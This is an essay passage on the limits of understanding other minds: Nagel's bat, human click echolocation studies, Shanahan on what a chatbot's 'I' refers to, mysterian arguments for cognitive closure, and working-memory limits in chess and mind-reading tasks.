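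Akins (1993), in *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, used research on bats' brains to argue that bats may not have a point of view. *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* sets out her argument and criticises it. Akins imagined a tiny pilot inside the bat, reading dials that show an insect's distance and direction and the bat's own speed. She then argued that the bat doesn't need the pilot, because simple rules could connect the dials to the wings, such as turning sharply upward whenever something large looms ahead. The bat's auditory neurons respond to narrow features of sound, and the bat seems to drop information it no longer needs as it closes in on an insect. If so, it may never form a picture of a world of objects.

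Bats do not behave much like simple reflex machines, as *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* points out. When a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat keeps making its final-stage calls or goes back one stage instead of restarting the hunt, as if it remembers what it was chasing. Bats can also tell needle-leaved trees from broad-leaved ones by their echoes, and they steer by landmarks they see. Many human auditory neurons, like those of bats, respond to narrow features, yet people still hear a world of objects. Even a simple reflex can come with an experience, as a sneeze does.

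Akins was probably wrong about bats, but her approach is useful. Nagel had thought we could safely attribute three-dimensional perception to bats, and Akins showed that even this depends on evidence. The neuroscientist James Simmons holds that bats do not seem to turn echoes entirely into a vision-like display, and that the timing of their neural responses directly affects what they perceive. If he is right, people who imagine sonar as a dim kind of eyesight are mistaken. None of this explains why a bat's brain activity comes with any experience, and Akins admitted that she had no reply to Nagel on that question.

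Nagel proposed that research could go further by developing an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences, at least in part, in terms that creatures incapable of having them could understand. He suggested starting by trying to explain sight to someone blind from birth. Comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" are of little use. Describing the structure of experience is more promising, since a blind person can learn that orange looks more like red than like blue, and that nothing looks both reddish and greenish all over. Nagel expected that such explanations would eventually reach "a blank wall", but he thought people could get much further than they had.

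### People who use echoes

Some blind people use a form of sonar, clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes from walls, poles and parked cars. Nagel mentioned this ability in a footnote and suggested that someone who knew what it was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's finer sonar is like.

Researchers have since measured how good human echolocation can be. In *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, Thaler, De Vos and colleagues (2019) tested eight blind people who had echolocated with clicks daily for more than three years. The participants could detect a change of 3 centimetres in the position of a disc half a metre away, and a change of 7 centimetres at a metre and a half.

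Skill at echolocation varies a lot between people and tasks. In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Evidence Accumulation in Human Click-Based Echolocation*, García-Lázaro and Teng (2026) played artificial clicks and echoes to four blind experts and 21 sighted novices, who had to say whether a virtual object one metre away was to the left or the right. Three of the experts, men who had been blind since infancy, were right 88 to 99.5 per cent of the time. The fourth, who lost his sight at 14 and teaches echolocation, scored 56.5 per cent, and the novices scored 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. Participants heard the sounds through earphones, so they could not use their own clicks or turn their heads to hear better, which may have lowered some people's scores more than others'.

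Two of the three early-blind experts became more precise as they heard more clicks, up to about eight, which suggests that they combined the echoes rather than relying on a single good one. García-Lázaro and Teng also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. For the best performer, a program could use these recordings to tell whether the echo came from the left or the right with up to 98 per cent accuracy, without anyone needing to know how the echo sounded to him.

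Sighted people can learn the skill too. Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021), in *Human click-based echolocation*, gave 12 blind and 14 sighted people 20 training sessions over ten weeks. At the start, they picked the larger of two discs 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and by the end 79 per cent. Their average time to get through a virtual maze fell from 119 seconds to 48 over the first 14 sessions. They stayed at chance in a control task without clicks, so they had learned to use the echoes and had not simply become familiar with the laboratory.

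The trainees gained a new way of perceiving by practising for 40 hours or more, which fits Nagel's view that imagination alone would not have provided it. Their training also shows that the range of experiences people can draw on isn't fixed at birth, and brain–computer interfaces might one day widen it further. But a trained person still has human ears and a human brain, and clicks a few times a second at most, while a bat about to catch an insect can call more than a hundred times a second.

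*Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation* (2011) reports that, in two blind expert echolocators, echoes produced extra activity in a brain area that normally handles vision, but not in the auditory cortex. Blindness might explain this, since the brain often reorganises after losing a sense. But Norman, Hartley and Thaler (2024), in *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults*, found that the primary visual cortex also responded more to echoes after ten weeks of training, in blind and sighted participants taken together. The scans do not show whether people come to experience echoes as sight, sound or something else.

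Asking someone what an experience is like does not always settle the question, because people can misdescribe their own experiences. In 1944, the psychologist Michael Supa and colleagues tested a blind man who was sure that he avoided obstacles by feeling them on the skin of his forehead, and that sound only distracted him. He changed his mind only after a long series of trials with and without sound, and several collisions. Even a bat that could talk might misdescribe what it is like to be a bat.

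### Wittgenstein's lion

Ludwig Wittgenstein had a different reason to doubt that talking would help. In *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, two years after his death, he wrote: "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He did not explain the remark, and philosophers still disagree about it.

Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Many readers connect this remark with his view that words get their meaning from the activities people share, which he called a form of life. A person understands "sorry" because they know about accidents, blame and forgiveness. On this reading, a lion's words would get their meaning from a lion's activities, so we could not work out what they meant. That seems too strong, because lions and people both eat, sleep, fear injury and look after their young, which would give a translator somewhere to start.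 And if nobody could make sense of the lion's noises, it is not clear why we should call them talking.

The lines just before Wittgenstein's remark about the lion suggest a weaker claim. He describes arriving in a country with entirely strange traditions and finding the people a mystery even after mastering their language. On this reading, we might translate everything the lion said without understanding why it said it or what mattered to it. This reading fits the text better and makes the limit less severe, since a foreigner who stays for years usually comes to understand the locals.

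Daniel Dennett thought we would understand a talking lion perfectly well, but he argued that language would make its mind so different from other lions' minds that it could tell us little about theirs. The same problem arises when people ask a chatbot about its inner life. The chatbot learned to talk from human writing, so its fluency is poor evidence that it has the experiences its words describe.

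### Minds without bodies

Philosophers have written a lot about whether AI systems could be conscious, but Yetter Chappell's *Low Res Consciousness* observes that they have given very little attention to what a conscious AI's experiences might be like. One exception is Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London and Google, who uses the term "conscious exotica" for beings that might be conscious but are very unlike us.

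Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, imagines a chart of possible minds, with human-likeness on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other. A brick is at the bottom of both. One region is for beings that are highly conscious but not at all like humans, and he calls it the "void of inscrutability" because he thinks nothing belongs there. People learned to use words like "conscious" by living with others in a shared world. If something behaves in complex ways but nobody can find any way to engage with it, Shanahan thinks the word doesn't apply.

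This view directly contradicts Nagel's, and his example of the Martians is a good reply to it. If the Martians found humans completely inscrutable, they would class us with the brick, and we would know they were wrong. Shanahan could answer that the Martians have only failed to find a way to engage with us. But then we could never be sure whether a being was truly inscrutable or we had just not yet found a way to engage with it.

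Chatbots are an odd case because their language is very human but almost nothing else about them is. Shanahan limits his discussion to systems like those of early 2024, which had no memory between conversations, and asks what "I" could refer to when one of them writes it. It might be the trained model (a large set of numbers), the program running on computers in a data centre, the copy of the model serving one user, or a single conversation. Suppose a chatbot writes, "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve." The current conversation won't change the model while it is under way, so "I" has to mean something larger than the conversation. But if the user then complains about what the chatbot wrote in another window, it can reasonably deny having written it, because "I" now means only this conversation.

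Shanahan thinks we don't have to choose between these uses of "I" and can move between them as the context requires. But none of the candidates for what "I" refers to behaves much like a human self. Someone can copy a conversation, edit the copy, merge it with another and have a different model continue it. The model may also hold thousands of conversations at once, none with access to the others. Many newer systems keep memories between conversations, which adds another candidate without ruling out the older ones.

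The word "now" is also hard to apply to a language model, which produces its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, with a separate computation for each. An operator could pause the model for a year between two tokens without changing the answer, whereas a child about to catch a ball can't be paused because the ball would keep moving. Shanahan argues that each of the model's computations still involves both past and future, because it takes in the whole conversation so far and predicts what comes next. He therefore resists the conclusion that the model's experience, if it has any, would be a series of isolated moments.

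He sees a bigger difference in how the moments follow one another. An animal's perceptions usually change little from one moment to the next, so it notices changes against a stable background. A model's successive tokens need not resemble each other. He compares human experience to a string of white pearls and the model's to a necklace of randomly coloured beads, in which change as people know it would not appear.

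Shanahan offers these images as poetry. He denies that there are hidden facts about the model's experience that they could match, and he expects society to settle how to talk about such systems as people live with them and learn how they work. When he asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to play an AI describing its sense of time, it wrote of "an infinite series of perfectly still pools". He values the image but doesn't treat it as a report of what Claude experiences.

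### Does the question have a subject?

The British philosopher Peter Hacker rejects the question even for animals. In *Is there anything it is like to be a bat?* (2002), he argues that "What is it like to be a soldier?" makes sense because a soldier could have been something else and can say what is good or bad about the life. Only a bat could be a bat, so no such comparison is possible. We can only ask what bats' lives are like, which zoologists can answer. He also denies that every experience has a special feel. Seeing a lamp post is usually neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and there may be nothing more to say about how it feels.

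Nagel can state his problem without the phrase "what it is like", even if Hacker is right about it. Unlike a bat, a zoologist who knows everything about bats' lives has never perceived a moth by sonar. Nagel asks how things are for the subject, and with a bat it is clear who the subject is.

With a chatbot, it is not clear what the subject would be. Someone who asks how things are for a language model has to say whether they mean the model, one running copy or one conversation, and the answer could be different for each. An octopus might conceivably house nine subjects, but it has a single body to start from. Hacker's complaint is therefore stronger against chatbots than against bats. But it doesn't show that no machine could be a subject, and a robot with one body and one continuous memory would avoid much of the difficulty.

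### What survives if Nagel is right

If Nagel is right, nobody can work out a bat's experience by imagining it, but most other reasoning about bats still works. He says that human scientists face no comparable obstacle in learning how a bat's brain works. A biologist with no idea how a chase feels to a bat can also predict that the bat will keep chasing a moth that has just dodged, because it remembers the moth and wants to eat it.

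We can also still reason about some aspects of an animal's experience. If an animal can't detect a difference between two sounds, they probably don't sound different to it. Researchers can measure the smallest differences it does detect and build up a description of the kind Nagel hoped for. We can also attribute broad kinds of experience, such as pain, to animals that share our ancestry, have similar nervous systems and react to injury much as we do.

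This last kind of reasoning is much weaker for language models. They do not share our ancestry or have bodies like ours. They learned their most human-like behaviour from text that humans wrote, so a model could write that it was happy whether or not it felt anything.

People can still study what a model represents, what it pursues and what it is likely to do. That is enough for deciding whether to let an AI system answer their email. But to know whether the system would suffer if mistreated, they need to know about its experience, and Nagel's argument gives them no method for finding out.

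## Are there things human brains can never understand?

Nagel's bat example raises a problem about knowing what another creature's experience is like. Several philosophers and linguists have defended a broader claim, that human brains can never understand some truths about nature, including truths unrelated to experience. Their critics call them the "new mysterians".

### The argument from biology

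Rats can learn many mazes, but no amount of training will teach them one whose solution follows the prime numbers. The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) explains in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* that they lack the concept. Every other animal seems to have similar limits, and the human brain also evolved, so it would be odd if ours alone could grasp everything. We should therefore expect some truths to be beyond us, even if we can't tell which.

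Under this argument, anyone who thinks humans are the exception has to justify that claim. The argument doesn't depend on any particular mystery, or on how long people have failed to solve one.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) called a mind "epistemically bounded" if the way it is organised puts significant limits on what it can believe. He thought any finite thinking system must have some structure that determines what it can represent, so there are bound to be thoughts that humans are not equipped to think. An AI system would have such limits too.

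Chomsky divides the things that puzzle people into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. In *What Can We Understand?* (2014), he borrows an idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Countless theories fit any set of observations, so scientists would never hit on a good one unless the mind considered only a narrow range of hypotheses. But a mind that favours some hypotheses must leave out others, just as the genes that give people arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings. Whether something is a mystery therefore depends on the kind of creature trying to understand it. Ants and bees, for example, navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments, if at all.

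Colin McGinn, the philosopher who coined the term "cognitive closure", agrees that such limits are universal but doubts this explanation. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he asks why being good at knowing some things should make an animal bad at knowing others, when some animals can see both ahead and behind. He thinks the limits exist because brains use a lot of energy and evolution doesn't favor abilities that bring no benefit. This argument is less certain than Chomsky's because, as McGinn accepts, useful abilities have by-products. Our hunter-gatherer ancestors didn't need calculus, for example, and nobody could have predicted from their needs that their descendants would learn it.

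McGinn also gave the most exact definition of closure, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A kind of mind *M* is closed to a property *P* if *M*'s ways of forming concepts can never enable it to grasp *P*. *P* may still be an ordinary part of nature. Monkeys' minds, for example, are closed to the property of being an electron.

McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as David Hume thought human minds did. Such a mind might watch water boil and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of a molecule. Physics would baffle it, and it might wrongly conclude that boiling was a miracle. McGinn thinks people are in the same position with consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain why brains have experiences, but that people can't find it through introspection, which doesn't reveal how experiences depend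 on the brain, or by studying the brain from outside.

He also argues that people could not understand a theory explaining how a bat's brain produces its experiences, because the theory would have to include a concept of those experiences, which people cannot form. This assumes that nobody can have the concept of an experience without having had that kind of experience. Even if that is true, people might still find a theory that explained human experience but not the bat's.

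### Can we understand a question but never its answer?

Daniel Dennett, who spent much of his career arguing that science could explain consciousness, thought the comparison with animals failed. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), a review of a book by McGinn, he points out that a monkey cannot understand questions about electrons any more than it can understand the answers. "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit," he writes. People are baffled by consciousness because they do understand the question. Dennett asks McGinn for a real creature that understands some question but could never understand the answer. The mind McGinn describes fits, but it is imaginary. Children often ask questions whose answers are beyond them, but they can understand those answers when they grow up.

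Dennett also had an argument from language. Chomsky and Fodor both say that people can understand an endless number of grammatical sentences. Dennett reasoned that, of all the books that anyone could write in short English sentences, one must contain the best possible solution to the problem of consciousness, and that people who can understand every sentence in it should be able to understand the solution. But understanding each sentence is not the same as understanding the book. A reader can parse every line of a textbook on quantum field theory and still not understand the theory.

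The philosopher Uriah Kriegel went further and held that understanding a question requires understanding its possible answers. That seems too strong, since a medieval doctor could ask what caused the plague without having any concept of a bacterium. The doctor could have learned the concept, but the two sides disagree about whether people can always learn the concepts they need.

In *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, the philosopher Erhan Demircioğlu (2016) defends the comparison with animals by dividing closure into two kinds. Closure is linguistic when grasping a property requires understanding questions about it, and non-linguistic when it doesn't. Dennett's objection works only for the linguistic kind. Dennett accepted that a chimpanzee may readily grasp things that a dog cannot. Neither animal can put a question into words, so the dog's failure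 must have another cause, and humans could fail for similar reasons.

Demircioğlu grants that people can understand a question about any property. Someone who knows no physics can still ask, "What is the property that physicists call space-time?" But if understanding a question requires so little, then being able to understand it is poor evidence that people can understand the answer.

Dennett's objection also doesn't cover questions that nobody can ask. Chomsky expects our innate equipment to limit the questions we can formulate as well as the answers. Like the monkey, a person facing a question they couldn't formulate would not feel baffled.

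So the comparison with animals still holds, but it doesn't prove much. Demircioğlu likens it to the philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth in having moons and getting light from the sun. Such an argument makes a possibility worth taking seriously, but it gives no reason to think that consciousness in particular is closed to us. Demircioğlu also finds it unclear which kind of closure McGinn has in mind for consciousness. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) continues Demircioğlu's dispute with Kriegel.

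### Having a theory without grasping it

In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue that the mysterians treat two different failures as one. People lack representational access to some part of the world if they can never form an accurate theory of it. They lack imaginative access if they have the theory but can't grasp it intuitively.

Anyone can follow a count of the corners and edges of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, but probably nobody can picture one as they can picture a cube. Sliding a square out of its own plane traces a cube, and sliding a cube in a fourth direction would trace a tesseract. The tesseract has the cube's 8 corners at the start of the slide and 8 more at the end, making 16. It also has the cube's 12 edges at the start and 12 more at the end, plus one edge traced by each of the 8 moving corners, making 32.

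Quantum mechanics is a more serious case, because it describes the actual world. Suppose a physicist sends single photons, the particles of light, towards a half-silvered mirror that offers each one two routes. A second such mirror brings the routes together again, and beyond it are two detectors, A and B. The theory gives each route to a detector a number called an amplitude, which can be negative or even complex (involving the square root of −1). To find the probability that a photon arrives, the physicist adds the amplitudes for the two routes and squares the size of the total. In a simple version of the device, the amplitudes are ½ and ½ for detector A, and ½ and −½ for detector B:

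- Probability at A = (½ + ½)² = 1
- Probability at B = (½ − ½)² = 0

If the physicist blocks one route, only one amplitude is left for each detector, and the probability at each becomes (½)² = ¼. The other half of the photons hit the block. Blocking a route therefore makes photons arrive at B, where none arrived before. A student can learn this calculation in an afternoon and get the right answer every time, but it doesn't fit any everyday picture of a particle taking one route or the other. The physicist Richard Feynman said nobody understands quantum mechanics, although its predictions are extremely accurate.

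Boudry and colleagues think that even the intuitive grasp improves with practice. Experienced physicists often sense that an answer is wrong before they can say why, and they can estimate a result before working it out. They do this partly by borrowing from things they already understand. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, for example, says that a particle cannot have both an exact position and an exact momentum. Waves in general have a similar property. A short pulse on a rope has a clear position but too few ripples to have a clear wavelength. If Δ*x* is the spread in position and Δ*k* the spread in how tightly the ripples are packed, then

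Δ*x* Δ*k* ≥ ½

Quantum theory adds that a particle's momentum *p* equals its wavenumber *k* times a constant, ħ. Multiplying both sides of the wave inequality Δ*x* Δ*k* ≥ 1/2 by ħ therefore gives Heisenberg's principle, Δ*x* Δ*p* ≥ ħ/2. Most of the principle describes ordinary waves, so someone who has made waves in a rope already has a feel for that part.

Comparisons can also build on one another. Ernest Rutherford explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system, which people had once found just as hard to accept. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect that a limit on human understanding, if there is one, would make progress take more and more time and resources without ever forcing it to stop.

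### How far can tools extend a mind?

People cannot detect X-rays with their senses alone or model the climate with their brains alone, but they do both with equipment. Boudry and colleagues argue that the mysterians consider only the unaided brain, when they should consider brains working together and using notation and instruments. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson particle, but the scientific community does. Dennett (1994) made a similar point earlier in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, calling the argument from animals "pseudo-biological" because it ignores language, the biggest biological difference between humans and other animals. Language lets each human brain benefit from the work of all the others, which no other animal's brain can do to anything like the same extent.

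Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens note that humans evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and predict that humans will never understand curved space-time. Their prediction would have been wrong, although human biology has barely changed since.

The aliens' mistake should make anyone wary of declaring a particular problem beyond human understanding. It is weaker evidence that no problem is, because a history of science mostly records mysteries that people solved or at least noticed. If there were questions that people could not even ask, that history would not include them.

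Chomsky argues that after Isaac Newton, scientists quietly gave up on making the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. Newton showed that gravity acts across empty space, but he thought the idea absurd, because he and his critics believed that understanding matter meant explaining it by objects pushing on each other. Nobody ever provided such an explanation. McGinn's *Mysterianism Revisited* makes a similar distinction between understanding a theory and understanding what the theory is about.

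The two sides agree about much of what physicists have achieved but disagree about whether to call the rest a mystery. Boudry and colleagues reply that if quantum mechanics counts as closed to humans, closure is far less alarming than it sounded. People build working technology on quantum mechanics, and they could have an equally good theory of consciousness and still be just as puzzled.

They also argue that a mysterian must show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would help with the problem. That is a reasonable demand to make of McGinn, who says confidently that people will never explain consciousness. Dennett complained that McGinn had ruled out the concepts of cognitive science, such as descriptions of the brain as software, without examining them. But nobody can test tools against the general claim that something is closed to humans, because it doesn't specify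 a problem. In a 2019 essay for The Conversation, Boudry accepts that some things may remain unknown forever but calls it arrogant to presume that they will, though it would be just as hard to justify presuming that they won't.

### Are humans universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything any mind could understand.

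Deutsch's argument draws on the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that a single machine, given the right program, can carry out any computation that any other such machine can. Deutsch thinks the laws of physics also allow a universal computer to simulate any physical process, including whatever goes on in a brain. If so, such a computer could reproduce any thought an alien or AI could have, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow any program too. Minds that can explain things would then differ only in speed and memory, and people can get more of both from machines.

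Being able to carry out a computation is weak evidence of being able to explain it. A small language model might contain a billion adjustable numbers and need about two billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. Someone doing one of these every second, without sleep, would need more than 60 years. They would then have reproduced the model's computation exactly for one token, perhaps the word "the", but would be no closer to knowing why the model produced that word.

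Deutsch could answer that nobody would try to understand a model that way, and that people would look for a shorter explanation in terms of larger parts. But Turing's result doesn't guarantee that one exists. Most long series of coin tosses, for example, have no description much shorter than the series itself. If the shortest explanation of something were too long for anyone to take in, a person could check every line without understanding the whole. A commenter in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, an online discussion, argues that a limit on how much people can take in therefore becomes a limit on what kinds of things they can understand. The commenter also notes that people can't wipe and reload their brains, so they may be stuck with whatever evolution fixed in place.

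Chomsky replies to Deutsch that endless progress can still leave things out, just as English has infinitely many sentences and none of them is Greek. This counters the idea that we will eventually understand everything because we can always go further. It doesn't answer Deutsch's claim about universality, which would cover Greek as well. But it's hard to see how people could confirm that claim using only their own minds. Another commenter in the same discussion observes that if there is something humans cannot think of, they can't think of it as a counterexample.

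Deutsch's argument rules out the idea that individual steps in an alien mind's thinking could be impossible for humans to understand, at least for AI systems that run on ordinary computers. Each step these systems take is arithmetic, and people designed the machines that do it.

### Limits on the tools, and limits on every mind

People may be able to overcome the limits of their brains by using language and mathematics, but those tools may have limits too. David Wolpert, a computer scientist trained in physics, considers this possibility in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022). He describes language as perhaps the most important "cognitive prosthesis" humans have developed, but calls it "horribly limited". Mathematics depends on human language, so it may be limited in the same way. If so, some things could remain beyond what people can express or understand,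 however much they add to these tools.

Wolpert poses this as a question, and nobody knows the answer. Mathematics has led people to ideas they did not expect. Many mathematicians once dismissed the square root of −1 as meaningless, but physicists now routinely use it to calculate quantum amplitudes.

In other work, Wolpert proved that some knowledge is impossible. If a machine that answers yes-or-no questions were asked, "Will your answer to this question be no?", either answer would be wrong. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) derived related limits for any physical device that observes, predicts or remembers, whatever the laws of physics. These limits mean that even in a universe without chance or chaos, no device could predict the whole future without error. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* places them alongside Turing's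 proof that no general method can tell whether a program will eventually stop.

Proving that a device can never do something requires an exact description of that kind of device and a derivation of the limit from it, as in these proofs. Nobody can do this for the human brain, because nobody has an exact enough description of what it can and can't represent. The limits Wolpert and Turing proved apply to every mind, so they give an AGI no advantage over us.

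### Which parts of an AGI could be closed to us?

The developers of an AGI could read every number inside it, run it again on the same input, and change one part to see what happened. No biologist can do all of this with a living octopus. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), however, people understand the hardware of present systems very well but find it increasingly hard to understand how a model reaches its decisions.

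Cognitive closure probably doesn't apply to predicting an AGI's behaviour, because people can improve their forecasts a little at a time. They might still predict it badly, and some of its behaviour might be unpredictable for any mind.

How an AI system works may be too complex for any one person to understand. If the shortest good explanation of one decision ran to a million pages, a large team with good software might be able to check all of it, but no member could hold more than a small part in working memory. Whether the team would understand the system depends partly on how understanding is defined. The question matters in practice because the person who has to approve or stop the system may need to grasp the reason for a decision, which they can't do by relying on colleagues who each understand one page.

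Some of the system's concepts could be closed to us in McGinn's sense, meaning that human ways of forming concepts could never produce them. This is a much stronger claim than saying that its concepts are currently hard to translate.

A machine's experience, if it has any, is the strongest candidate for something about it that human brains can never understand. Nagel's problem would apply to what the experience was like, and McGinn's to whether there was any. If people can never identify the property that makes a brain conscious, they can't check whether a machine has it. Even a complete printout of the machine's numbers wouldn't help, because nobody would know what to look for.

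### "Not yet" or "never"?

McGinn himself calls the long failure to explain consciousness "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", because solving the problem might take a genius or better physics. Vlerick (2014) stresses that the mysterians' claim is about what people could not know even in principle.

Experiments on human abilities could provide better evidence, and Chomsky thinks they could help map the boundary between problems and mysteries. The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* discusses the linguist Moro's work on "impossible languages", which have rules unlike those of any real human language. In one experiment, German speakers learned some real rules of Italian and some invented ones, such as always putting "no" after the third word of a sentence. A brain region involved in grammar became more active as they learned the real rules,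 but not the invented ones, which they presumably learned by treating them as a puzzle. People may therefore be able to work out by other means something that is closed to one mental faculty, so a test of closure has to let people use every means available.

The rats in the prime-number maze suggest what cognitive closure would look like from outside. More training does not help them at all, while another kind of mind finds the pattern easily. If a problem were only very hard for people, extra time, better notation or a larger team should bring at least some progress. No progress from any of these would be a stronger sign of closure, though it could also mean that everyone was making the same mistake.

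Until now, people have had no other mind to compare themselves with on the hardest questions. Chomsky remarks that a differently structured intelligence might find our mysteries simple and wonder why we can't solve them. An AGI could be that intelligence. Suppose it answered a question that people understood, its answer passed every test they could devise, and years of patient teaching left even the best students unable to make any sense of it. That would come close to the example Dennett asked McGinn for. It would still not prove that humans could never understand the answer, because the AGI might be a bad teacher, or a later one might explain it better.

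Someone deciding whether to release an AI system can't wait for this question to be settled. For that decision, a gap in understanding that lasts 50 years is as serious as a permanent one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests that knowing a system is beyond our understanding may be useful in itself. Pierucci and colleagues ask how people should act if they can reliably control and verify a system before they fully understand it, a question that arises whether full understanding is decades away or impossible.

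## What does abstraction add to a limited mind, and what does it hide?

Even if no truth is permanently beyond human understanding, people have to think with a small working memory. Psychologists have measured its limits in several ways, and their results help explain why people leave out most of the detail when they describe complicated things, including other minds.

### How much people can hold in mind

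In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can briefly remember about seven items. Cowan (2000) argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* that the real limit is about four, and that people often remember more by grouping items. Someone who sees the letters FBICBSIBMIRS may notice the initials of four American organisations, and then has four things to remember instead of twelve. Cowan calls each group a chunk, meaning a set of concepts closely linked to one another in long-term memory and only loosely linked to whatever else the person has in mind. To measure the limit, researchers have to prevent grouping, for example by showing too much at once or by making people repeat a word so that they can't rehearse.

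In one common test, people glimpse *N* coloured squares, then see the squares again and say whether a marked one has changed colour. Suppose someone remembers *k* of the squares and, for the rest, guesses "changed" with probability *g*. Their chance *h* of spotting a real change and their chance *c* of correctly reporting no change are

*h* = *k*/*N* + (1 − *k*/*N*)*g*

*c* = *k*/*N* + (1 − *k*/*N*)(1 − *g*)

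Adding the two lines cancels the guessing term and leaves *k* = *N*(*h* + *c* − 1). With eight squares, a person who is right 75 per cent of the time on both kinds of trial therefore remembers about four of them.

Researchers still disagree about the number. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared the test that uses briefly shown squares with one in which people learn a different key for each of nine visual features and respond to figures that combine several. Earlier work with the second test had put the limit above six. In their own experiments, the second test gave a limit about one unit higher than the squares test, and they suggest that comparing the squares uses up the missing unit. Other psychologists doubt that memory has a fixed number of slots, and think people spread their attention over all the items and remember each one less precisely.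 Cowan's later article *The Magical Mystery Four* gives a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults.

Working out how things affect one another is harder than remembering them. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) showed bar graphs to 30 academics and graduate students who were used to reading such data, and asked them to complete a description of each. A graph might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. The two variables interact because the effect of freshness depends on the flavour. A third variable, such as icing, could change how much the flavour matters. The hardest problems had five variables. Participants could not solve the problems one piece at a time, because the answer depended on all the variables together.

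Participants were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. The researchers matched the number of bars when comparing harder problems with easier ones, so the amount on the page doesn't explain the difficulty. Participants made comments such as "I kept losing information", according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005). The study was small and used one unfamiliar task, so four may not be the limit for every kind of problem. People who are overloaded may also adopt an abstraction without choosing it. In its announcement of the results, the University of Queensland (2005) warned that a worker with too many variables to consider may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision.

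### Minds inside minds

People also lose track of what others think about one another. "Ana thinks that Ben wants Carla to believe he is ill" has three levels, one for each mental state. Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall (1998), in *Theory-of-mind deficits and causal attributions*, tested 77 students on five stories. Mistakes rose steeply when a question had five levels, but not when it had five ordinary facts. Van Duijn (2016) explains in *The lazy mindreader* that most later papers call this fifth level the sixth because they also count the participant's own knowledge of the answer.

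The test had serious flaws. *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks* (O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues, 2015) examined 50 of its questions about mental states and found that 13 broke up into separate, simpler claims and another seven could not be answered from the stories. The researchers wrote new stories, had actors perform them on film, and concluded that people can follow at least seven levels. Jones, Trott and Bergen repeated the result, including with a stricter measure.

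However, people can often answer such questions without following the whole chain. *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?* (Wilson, Hruby and colleagues, 2023) lists 16 ways of following only part of a nine-level question from another study, 14 of which give the same answer as the full chain. The researchers found similar problems in more than half the questions that O'Grady and colleagues had used. When they wrote five-level questions on which these shortcuts would fail, participants got 17 per cent right, compared with 80 per cent on the older questions. In a second experiment, large bonuses, encouragement to take their time and help with a strategy raised the score on the new questions to 45 per cent.

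Wilson and colleagues also calculated how quickly the possibilities multiply. If *A* people can each believe one of *L* things, the number of possibilities at level *R* is

*AL*(*AL* − *L*)^(*R* − 1)

Hide-and-seek with two players and two hiding places has 4 possibilities at the first level and 64 at the fifth. A third player raises the number at the fifth level to 1,536. People are unlikely to be able to keep track of all these unaided, and the experiments with stricter questions suggest that most can't. *What makes social abilities sophisticated?* (2025) also calls the evidence for very deep mind-reading weak.

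*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-4 did better than British adults on the deepest questions, which had five levels by the count used here. The researchers used new stories but based their test on the one Kinderman and colleagues had used, so shortcuts could have helped both the people and the model.

### How chess players get round the limit

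People can think about more by making each item in working memory stand for more. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds, then had them rebuild the positions from memory. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed an average of 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four.

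Chase and Simon then tested the players on positions with the pieces placed at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master therefore did better on real positions because he could see familiar arrangements where the beginner saw separate pieces, not because he had a larger memory in general.

Chase and Simon also had the players copy a position that stayed in view, to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Players usually placed pieces in bursts, less than two seconds apart, until they needed to look back at the original. Chase and Simon took each burst to be one chunk and looked for the same bursts when players worked from memory. They proposed that a player's short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to retrieve the arrangement from long-term memory. A word can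 also serve as this kind of label. Someone who hears "mortgage" doesn't have to keep a house, a bank, a debt and 25 years of payments in mind separately.

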